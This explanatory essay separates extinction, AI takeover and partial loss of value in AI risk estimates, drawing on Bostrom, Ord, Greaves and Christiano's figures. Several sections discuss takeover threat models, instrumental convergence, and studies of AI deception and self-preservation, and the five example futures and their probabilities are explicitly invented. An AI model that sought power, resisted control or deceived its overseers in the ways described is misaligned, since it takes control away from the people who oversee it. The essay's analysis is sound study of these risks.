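# Extinction, AI takeover and partial loss of value as separate outcomes in AI risk estimates

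## The question and the terms it needs

Estimates of AI risk are probabilities that researchers, company leaders and forecasters assign to very bad outcomes from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field often call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and often leave "doom" undefined. It can mean human extinction. It can also mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power, whether or not people survive. Or it can mean a future in which people survive but achieve only a small part of what was possible. Two people who both put the risk from AI at 20% may therefore have different events in mind, and one person can give estimates of 10%, 20% and more than 70% without contradiction if each is for a different event.

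Published estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, show how easily AI takeover and human extinction can be confused. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% risk of AI eventually taking control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range as Hinton's chance that AI causes human extinction. Both could be accurate, since Hinton could put takeover at 20% and extinction at 10%, but someone who reads only one of the articles cannot tell which outcomes the range covers. Axios also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover any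 of the outcomes above and several others. In the same article, Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and has published separate figures for several of these events, distinguishes the outcomes more carefully. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better safeguards, and says that most people *could* die if that happens.

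### Estimates, misalignment and power

An AI risk estimate is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly somebody believes that something will happen. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from records of thousands of houses, but there are no records of civilisations that built superhuman AI. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable" and then that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Some estimates can still be better made than others. Harford draws on Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and who made vague predictions testable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. This does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Tetlock is now part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks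 Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds upwards. People can observe the smaller disasters, which might provide evidence about the larger ones.

Naming the event and the deadline also helps to tell real disagreements from differences in wording. The project's AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%, according to Harford. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%. If AI killed everybody by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's number must put the chance of a billion deaths above 10% too. The forecasters and Hubinger therefore disagree about what is likely to happen, since no choice of definitions reconciles their estimates.

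An AI system is aligned to a party if it pursues what that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues something else (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Because alignment is always to a particular party, a system can be perfectly aligned to a developer with bad intentions. Developers shape a modern system's goals through training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says can go wrong in two ways. Training can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more accurate. A system can also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, then moved the coin, and the agent ignored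 it and went to the old location. Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hard to see as a threat to anyone.

A misaligned system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A robot that has been destroyed cannot fetch coffee, so staying in operation is useful whatever the robot is for, and so are money, computing hardware and freedom from interference. Philosophers and AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises it using decision theory and finds some truth in it, but an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals cannot always tell which of its options carries more power. The idea is more predictive for agents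 with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad is more sceptical. Money is useful for most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument that AI systems would seek to take over therefore has to show that they would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower all of humanity to gain power. Experiments have not settled this. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is explicitly not a probability.

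### Five example futures

The differences between the outcomes are easier to see in particular cases. The five below are invented, and simpler than anything likely to happen.

In the *empty world*, humans die out and no intelligent life from Earth follows. Suppose a small group uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The data centres shut down within weeks because nobody is running the power stations, and nothing from Earth ever reaches another star.

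*AI replacement* also leaves no humans alive, but an AI civilisation carries on. AI systems take over, people die in the process or soon afterwards, and the AIs spread through space and build whatever serves their goals. This definition leaves open whether the AIs have experiences and whether anything they build is worth having.

In the future called *preserved humans*, AIs also take over, but they keep people alive. Several billion people live on Earth in good health, perhaps richer than anyone today, and have no say over what happens anywhere else. The AIs use all the other star systems.

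In the *mediocre human future*, there is no takeover and people stay in charge. They cure most diseases and end poverty, but then settle into an arrangement that wastes nearly all their remaining potential. Perhaps they never go far beyond the solar system, or they spend most of the resources they find there on rivalry and status. Many people living in this world would call it good.

A *near-best future* is one that realises most of the achievable value. In it, people keep control long enough to work out what is worth doing. Then they and any other minds they choose to create do it across a large part of the space they can reach.

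A hypothetical forecaster is sure that one of these five will happen and assigns them the probabilities in the table. The percentages are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Future | Probability | Are humans alive? | Who holds power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 2% | No | Nobody |
| AI replacement | 8% | No | AIs |
| Preserved humans | 12% | Yes | AIs |
| Mediocre human future | 50% | Yes | Humans |
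| Near-best future | 28% | Yes | Humans |

This forecaster's probability of extinction is 10% (the first two rows), the probability of takeover is 20% (the second and third rows), and the probability of ending up anywhere other than the near-best future is 72%. Any of the three could honestly be given as p(doom). The table also gives the chance that a takeover ends in extinction, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%, though people seldom state this number. Another forecaster might give the same 20% for takeover but expect a quite different outcome, believing that every takeover kills everyone.

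### Expected value and the size of the future

Expected value is a way of weighing outcomes by how likely they are: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, has a ready example. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%, the expected number of lives saved would be 0.001 times the world's population of more than eight billion, which is over eight million. Nobody thinks that exactly eight million people would be saved. Almost certainly the work would make no difference to whether anyone survives, and there is a one in a thousand chance that it would save everyone. Expected value treats that gamble as worth the same as saving eight million people for sure. (Gowers uses the term "x-risk" for extinction by AI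 alone. Many writers use it for existential risk, which covers more than extinction.)

Gowers's sum includes only people alive today. It would be far larger if it included future people, because a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use the matter and energy of other planets, other stars and perhaps other galaxies (its reachable resources). The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars. If only one in a million of them ever supported a population the size of Earth's today, that would be a hundred thousand Earths, with some 800 trillion people alive at once. For that single generation, 0.1% of 800 trillion is 800 billion people, a hundred thousand times Gowers's figure.

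On a moral view that adds up future lives and gives each the same weight as a present one, a tiny change in the probability that the long future goes well can therefore outweigh any benefit to people now living. This assumes that spreading through space is feasible, that the lives there would be good, and that extinction would leave the stars unused. The last assumption holds in the empty world but fails in AI replacement, because the AIs would be using the stars. On a view that gives no weight to people who may never exist, the answer stays at eight million.

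### Four moral views

Total utilitarianism, or totalism, is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, no matter who has that welfare. *Suicidal Compassion*, an AI Frontiers essay by a critic of the view, describes totalism's impartiality as giving no preference to humans or any other species.

Person-affecting views hold that what matters is how an outcome affects particular people, usually those who already exist. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses a version that also includes people who will exist in the near future.

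Species preservationism is the view that the survival of humankind matters in its own right, beyond the welfare of individual people. Someone who holds this view would consider it a loss if the last generation died childless, even if its members were content.

On the cosmopolitan view, minds and ways of life very unlike ours can matter as much as ours do. *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, presents this as a lesson from history, because people have often found strangers' ways repugnant at first and later come to value them. A cosmopolitan can still think that some possible AI civilisations would be worthless, but not merely because they are strange.

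The views can overlap. For instance, total utilitarians are normally cosmopolitans, but a cosmopolitan may care about things other than welfare and may reject adding welfare up.

### How likely and how bad

The probability of an outcome is one question and its badness is another, and a single risk figure often contains answers to both. A well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the join visible. In the version that Thorstad sets out, it consists of six claims about the period up to 2070:

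1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

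The first five are, at least roughly, predictions that an observer in 2070 could check. The sixth is a value judgement. It depends on some facts, such as what the AIs do with their power and how they treat people, but a person could know all of those facts and still be unsure whether to call the result a catastrophe. Thorstad lists several possible grounds for rejecting it. One is that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Another is that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than humans.

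Two people can make the same forecast of what AI systems will do and still report different risks. Suppose they agree on everything up to the fifth claim and put the chance of full disempowerment at 20%. One is certain that disempowerment would be a catastrophe and reports a risk of 20%. The other thinks there is about a 50% chance that it would be, and reports 10%.

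## Definitions of existential catastrophe, extinction, takeover and partial loss

Whether full disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how the term is defined. The standard definitions all cover more than extinction, but AI takeover is hard to classify under most of them.

### Bostrom's classes and Ord's

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as dangers that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and sorted them into four groups. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a sudden disaster. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop beyond present-day humanity. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but gradually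 loses nearly everything we value.

AI takeover appears in two of these groups. In one of the bangs, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. In one of the shrieks, a superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals that its makers gave it by mistake. These could easily be the same event. The calculator story also fits poorly among the bangs, because the superintelligence, which came from Earth, still exists at the end.

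*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in a journal in 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This is now the most often quoted definition. The paper also replaced the earlier groups with four new classes based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable.

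- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that delivers only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right later.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them for ever.

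The class name "human extinction" is misleading, because by "humanity" Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth. "Intelligent" here means roughly able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI civilisation would qualify, so AI replacement, the example future in which every human dies and AIs spread through space, is not human extinction in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom discusses a version of it under flawed realisation, in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds and the future is wealthy and capable but arguably has nobody to enjoy the wealth. If the machines were conscious and led excellent lives, the outcome might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

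Bostrom points out that the first two classes have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a value judgement. Most AI takeovers would count as flawed realisation if the AIs reach technological maturity. A forecaster who estimates existential risk from AI using this definition therefore has to judge what the AIs' civilisation would be worth, even if all humans are dead.

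Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, and distinguishes three types. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord leaves the threshold deliberately vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as requiring that the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains, though there may still be a remote chance of recovery. A catastrophe in this sense need not hurt anyone at the time. Ord compares a civilisation that permanently gives up further technological progress to parents who decide not to educate their child, even though the child may feel fine.

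A takeover could belong to any of Ord's types. If the AIs kill everyone, the outcome is most naturally called extinction. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reads Ord's "humanity" as shorthand for the same broad category as Bostrom's, and on that reading a lifeless AI civilisation would be a dystopia. If the AIs leave a few survivors living by subsistence farming, the outcome is a collapse. If they leave several billion people healthy and comfortable, as in the preserved humans future, the only type that could apply is dystopia, and only if the AIs do little of value with everything else.

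### Greaves's search for a definition

Greaves considers a series of definitions and replaces each one that misclassifies some case. The simplest is that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. One problem is that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only an early extinction could be a catastrophe. Another is that the species as such does not matter from an impartial point of view. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists would call them a new species, that would be no cause for concern. Greaves says the same about replacement by AI, provided that the AI has the properties that make humans special, which Greaves takes to be high intelligence and a high capacity for well-being.

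The improved candidate definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this definition, replacement by AI would be a catastrophe if the AIs were not sentient. But Greaves adds in a footnote that a takeover by non-sentient AI that also wiped out humanity need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. The underlying aim is a long future with many good lives, whether or not the beings in charge are the ones living them.

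This definition still leaves out too much. A nuclear war could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level for the rest of its existence, or a totalitarian regime with advanced technology could take permanent control of the world. Both outcomes seem about as bad as extinction, even though humanity survives. People who hold person-affecting views, or who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, may also deny that extinction would be enormously bad, but still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad or worse.

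A definition also has to specify when the badness is measured. Suppose an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that an immediate, painless extinction would destroy. If somebody helps a stranger across the road, the delay could change who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children could set up a permanent world dictatorship. On this definition, helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication "arguably a little strange" but not absurd, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and the implication gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads.

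Those who want to avoid the strange result can switch to expected value. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. Write E for that expected value as things stand, E(C) for what it would be if event C happened, and E(X) for what it would be if humanity painlessly died out at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

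E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a sensible choice for α and that 50% would be reasonable too.

The choice affects whether a partial loss of value counts as a catastrophe. The hypothetical forecaster above gives 28% to the near-best future, 50% to the mediocre human future, 12% to preserved humans and 10% to the two futures without people. If these are worth 100, 10, 1 and 0 (also invented numbers), the expected value of the future is about 33. If humanity settled irreversibly into the mediocre future, the expected value would fall to 10. That loss of about 70% is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Settling irreversibly into the future with preserved humans would lose about 97%, which is a catastrophe for either value of α.

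A more pessimistic forecaster might give the near-best future only a 1% chance and the mediocre one 77%, and agree with the first forecaster about everything else. The pessimist's expected value is already below 9, so settling into the mediocre future would be a slight improvement. Only the first forecaster can therefore call that future an existential catastrophe, even though both agree about what it would be like and how much it is worth. The definition of partial value loss used here compares an outcome with what was achievable, so the mediocre future counts as a partial loss for both forecasters.

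An event can lower estimates of the future's value without making the future worse. Suppose an AI-backed dictatorship has taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that nobody will ever be able to overthrow it. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value collapses, but the discovery did not cause the problem. If E(C) simply means the expected value after learning that C has happened, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what would follow if C happened, while keeping the probabilities of earlier events fixed, an operation decision theorists call counterfactual imaging. On that reading, the takeover was the existential catastrophe.

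Bostrom and Ord both write about potential, and Greaves asks whether it differs from expected value. Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, so even a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce potential in this sense. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course of action. That would exclude many of the cases people worry about, which are bad because humanity would not follow that course. The remaining option is to take account of how likely the various futures are, which makes potential the same as expected value.

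### Three questions about the same future

None of these definitions separates extinction from takeover, because they were designed to group bad futures together. Human extinction concerns who is alive in a given future, AI takeover concerns who is in control, and partial value loss concerns how much value results. A single future can involve all three outcomes or only one.

| Future | Who is alive? | Who is in control? | How much of the achievable value results? | Class in Bostrom's 2012 scheme |
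|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | No humans, no AIs | Nobody | Almost none | Human extinction |
| AI replacement | AIs, if they count as alive | AIs | Anywhere from less than none to a great deal | Flawed realisation, or no catastrophe |
| Preserved humans | Humans and perhaps AIs | AIs | A tiny share from human lives, plus whatever the AIs' civilisation is worth | Flawed realisation, or no catastrophe |
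| Mediocre human future | Humans | Humans | A small part | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if technology stops short of maturity |
| Near-best future | Humans and any minds they create | Humans | Most of it | None |

The entries in the value column depend on a moral view, as does the last step of Carlsmith's argument. They are entirely unsettled for the two futures in which AIs rule.

The overlap also means that the probabilities of extinction and takeover cannot simply be added. The forecaster above puts extinction at 10% and takeover at 20%, but the chance of at least one is 22%, because AI replacement, at 8%, counts as both. Even precise forecasts of extinction and takeover don't give the probability of partial value loss, because it can happen without either. This forecaster puts 50% on a future in which people survive and stay in charge but waste most of what they could have had.

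### Finer scales

Three questions with short answers still leave a lot out, especially about value. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, and Rob Bensinger use seven bins for how good the future is. The scheme appears in an essay that Bensinger edited and expanded.

| Bin | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | A loss of more than 5%, but still at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary humans |
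| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

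The bins classify futures by their value, regardless of how they come about. To account for control, Soares gives separate rough probabilities for the bins in four scenarios: humans with the help of superintelligence, humans without it, aliens, and misaligned AI.

The standards are very demanding because the comparison is always with the whole reachable universe. Several billion people could live happily on Earth for a billion years, but if nothing of value happened anywhere else, their future would not come close to Pretty Good. It would be one of the two kinds of Meh, depending on how much conscious experience counts as a lot. This applies whether AIs or humans are in charge, so preserved humans and the mediocre human future could fall into the same category. The scale also includes futures that are worse than nothing, which "partial value loss" leaves out because it stops at zero. For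 example, an AI takeover that led to suffering on a huge scale would be worse than extinction on most moral views.

John David Pressman, a writer on AI, takes apart the word "doom" instead. Pressman used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, with the warning that the word ran several ideas together, and then decided not to give a figure in public until those ideas had been explained. There are seven of them, which Pressman describes as layers of an onion:

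1. People lose their place in the social world, because machines are better than they are at everything, including being company.
2. The hoped-for future of abundance without death never arrives.
3. Populations shrink, as wars with autonomous weapons kill people faster than falling birth rates can replace them and states come to rely on machines.
4. An AI successor species, recognisably similar to us in its interests, wipes us out and settles the universe.
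5. An AI with a pointless goal turns everything into something worthless, in the standard example paperclips.
6. Somebody discovers a "recipe for ruin", a technology that destroys civilisation once people know how to make it.
7. AIs torture people instead of killing them.

These layers are a mixture of feelings, disappointments, causes and outcomes, so they don't form a scale. For instance, a recipe for ruin is one way to reach the empty world. The list is more useful as a record of what people may have in mind when they answer a question about doom, and Pressman thinks that moving between the layers makes people seem to agree more than they do. The third layer can sound like extinction but isn't. Pressman compares it with the fall in the number of horses in the United States from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023, which is a terrible outcome for a species but still leaves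 millions alive.

In both the fourth and fifth layers, every human is dead and AIs are in control, so the first two of the three questions have the same answers. Pressman still regards the layers as morally very different, because the successors might be conscious, care about one another and enjoy their lives, and the paperclips would not.

### Cases near the boundaries

Humans could lose control to AIs gradually, without a coup. In gradual disempowerment, a scenario that Jan Kulveit and colleagues examined in 2025, AIs take over more and more of the work in the economy and the institutions that run society, and human influence shrinks as human labour becomes less necessary. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) accepts that humanity could end up at the mercy of AIs, but argues that many people might notice little difference because almost every individual already has next to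 no say in how the world runs.

If every AI in this story does exactly what its owner wants, there is disempowerment but no AI takeover, since takeover as used here requires AIs that act against their developers' intentions. If the AIs are misaligned but never need to fight, the outcome is a slow takeover. A forecaster asked about "AI takeover" and one asked about "loss of human control" might therefore give different answers about the same course of events.

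Gradual loss is also a problem for definitions that require an event. Suppose that each of twenty changes removes a tenth of the remaining expected value. Only about 12% is left at the end, yet no single change comes close to a 50% loss threshold. Convergence Analysis argues that the term existential catastrophe should cover such cases, even when nobody notices anything catastrophic. One definition that Greaves considers could cover them. It uses objective chances rather than anyone's evidence, and it compares the expected value of the future at two dates, so it can include losses that build up between them.

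People might also hand over the world on purpose. If the last generation of humans chose to have no children and leave everything to AI successors, humans would go extinct without a takeover, because the AIs would be doing what people wanted. For Ord, consent does not prevent an existential catastrophe. His examples of a "desired dystopia", which Convergence Analysis quotes, include a world where we deliberately replace ourselves with something we don't realise is much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Bostrom, however, warns that changing into something that is no longer *Homo sapiens* might be very desirable, and that permanently ruling out any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

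Uploads make it harder to say whether humanity has gone extinct. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer by imitating the processes of a particular person's brain, and a successful one would, as Bostrom describes it, preserve that person's memories, values and consciousness. If everyone uploaded and no biological humans remained, some people would say that humanity had survived in a new form and others that it had died out. Convergence Analysis would not call it extinction if the uploads were successors we would be happy to have. Under the definition used here, that no human being is left alive, the answer depends on whether an upload is a human being, so forecasters who cover such scenarios need to state which they assume.

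The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further, using "the future of humanity" for everything that develops out of present civilisation, which in the distant future may include few or no biological humans. In a discussion below the essay, its author describes a scenario in which AIs let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. This would preserve the future of humanity in the author's sense. On a person-affecting view, it is about as bad as permanent extinction because everyone alive now still dies, but someone who cares about the survival of the species might think it much better.

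In a simpler case, a dictator or small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. Bostrom lists this among the shrieks, alongside takeover by a flawed superintelligence, because the future might reflect only the peculiar values of a few owners. This is not an AI takeover, because the AIs follow orders. But saying that "humans" are in control is too imprecise, since almost everyone has lost any say over the future, just as they would have if the AIs had disobeyed. Estimates of existential catastrophe usually include this case, while estimates of takeover leave it out.

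In the last case, people live well even though humanity loses nearly all the resources it could have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. Suppose the AIs take over without killing anyone, keep all but one of those galaxies, and leave that one for humanity to live in as it pleases. A galaxy like the Milky Way could support vastly more people than have ever lived, and superintelligent help could make their lives about as good as anyone could wish. Yet if value grows in proportion to resources and the AIs do nothing worthwhile with their share, more than 99.9999999% of the achievable value is lost. Someone who cares mainly about people now living could regard this as close to the best possible result, while a total utilitarian could regard it as almost as bad as extinction.

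### One term or several

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field has combined questions it should have kept separate. They note that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress, a grouping many people would find odd. They also argue that vaguer definitions based on "potential" or "value" can hide moral assumptions behind more neutral-looking language. Such definitions also leave it unclear how much has to be lost, and how permanently, before a risk assessor should count the loss as an existential catastrophe.

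The vaguer definitions are also somewhat circular. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks and then take time to work out what its potential is, a stage called the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe from destruction without already having some idea of what that potential is. Extinction is an easier case because most people can agree to avoid it, whatever they want from the future.

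Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the subject into four parts. Extinction ethics would cover how good or bad human extinction would be. Existential ethics would cover the merits of different forms of society, including which futures are worth protecting. The other two parts would cover what contributes to global catastrophes and what contributes to extinction. These two are closer to ordinary risk analysis, and people with very different values could work on them together. Cremer and Kemp also argue that the split is needed for a practical reason, which is that news reports have repeatedly presented Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

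The best argument for keeping a single term is that decision-makers often need to compare these outcomes, and a definition limited to extinction makes the others easy to forget. Bostrom complained that most earlier discussion had covered only extinction, although the other classes could involve losses of comparable size. If that is right, a policy that prevented extinction by establishing a permanent world tyranny would achieve very little, yet an analyst who looked only at the probability of extinction would call it a success. Greaves makes the related point that people who doubt extinction would be so bad still need a word for the futures they do consider disastrous.

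These arguments support using "extinction" and "takeover" for forecasts, because forecasters can say in advance what would count as either, and using the umbrella term "existential catastrophe" for decisions, once the person using it has said how much each outcome is worth. Cremer and Kemp's proposal needs one addition to work for AI. Definitions of global catastrophe usually require an enormous death toll, such as a tenth of the world's population, so a takeover in which nobody dies would be neither a global catastrophe nor an extinction. The proposal would leave such a takeover to ethicists, even though whether AIs have taken all the power from humans is as much a matter of fact as whether anyone is still alive.

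## What published risk estimates count

Few published estimates distinguish between extinction, takeover and loss of value. Paul Christiano published a set that does in 2023. People kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he gave separate answers to several versions of the question.

### Christiano's numbers from 2023

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build AIs that share our values or care much about helping us. He assigned 15 percentage points to a takeover by AIs that humans build and 7 to a later takeover by smarter AIs that those AIs build.

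He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of this, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within those ten years. That total consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

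The three headline numbers overlap heavily, so adding them would count many futures two or three times. Christiano's breakdown is detailed enough to sort the possible futures into a grid.

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Neither | 0% | 54% | 54% |
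| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover, mass death or both at 31%. His 46% estimate for a damaged future includes 26 percentage points for outcomes in which most people survive the decade. Reading the 46% as the chance of mass death would more than double his actual figure of 20%.

The top row assumes that the takeovers happen within the ten years. Christiano said in the discussion below his post that he thought nearly all of them would. But the deaths could come later. If AIs took over in year three and most people died in year fifteen, the takeover would count towards the 22% but the deaths would not count towards the 11%. A reader pointed out that the share of takeovers that eventually kill most people is therefore at least 11 out of 22, or 50%.

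Christiano did not say how the 11 points of takeover deaths divide between AIs that humans build and later AIs. Later takeovers have only 7 points, so at least 4 of the 11 must come from human-built AIs. If human-built AIs take over, the chance that most people die within the decade could therefore be anywhere from 4 in 15 (27%) to 11 in 15 (73%).

Christiano's estimates also don't include a probability of extinction. He explained that by "most" he meant more than half, which could leave about four billion people alive. The probability of extinction within the decade can't be higher than 20%, but the 11 points for takeover deaths could include a lot of extinction or none. Christiano called the other 9 points "additional extinction probability" in one place, and later said this was imprecise but probably close. If nearly all of those 9 points are extinction, his probability of extinction is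 between about 9% and 20%.

The 46% also depends on a value judgement. Christiano wrote that a takeover may not be an objectively terrible future, but he counted every takeover as irreversible damage because humanity would have given up control over its destiny. As with the last step of Carlsmith's argument, someone who disagreed with this judgement could accept all the forecasts and still report a lower number.

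Christiano warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. A researcher who replied with similar rough guesses put the chance of takeover at 24% and of doom at 31%, but the chance of everyone dying at only 15% to 20%. The last figure was lower because many humans lived reasonable lives in about half the takeovers the researcher pictured. The researcher also left 33% for futures that fit none of the categories.

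### Individual estimates from 2025 and 2026

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 2026) estimates the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. It gives no separate probability for deaths. The 15% can't be compared directly with Christiano's earlier 22%, which had no end date. If he still put the overall risk at 22%, a 15% risk by 2029 would leave 7% for all later years. The new figures show that he now considers the danger close, but not whether his overall estimate has risen.

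Two months later he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He may still have held his earlier one-year estimate of 4%, even though 10% is more than double that, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms (a factor of 2.5 rather than 4).

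Two other numbers from the same interview are easy to mistake for takeover estimates. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year. This is a forecast of AI's capabilities, and an AI that could overthrow a government might not try. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as giving a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Developers may not do so, and "disastrously" could mean extinction, AI takeover or partial loss of value.

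In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, separated takeover from extinction. He put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in human extinction within the following 300 years. Together these imply about a 9% chance that a takeover happens within ten years and leads to extinction within 300 years after that.

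Other recent estimates cover extinction alone. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That is close to Shlegeris's implied 9%, though Nanda's figure is a minimum and Shlegeris's comes from multiplying two rough guesses. Comparing Nanda's 10% with Shlegeris's 35% would suggest a large disagreement that may not exist.

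### What the surveys asked

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 respondents for the 2024 survey. The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and people quote its risk questions most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording and results of those questions.

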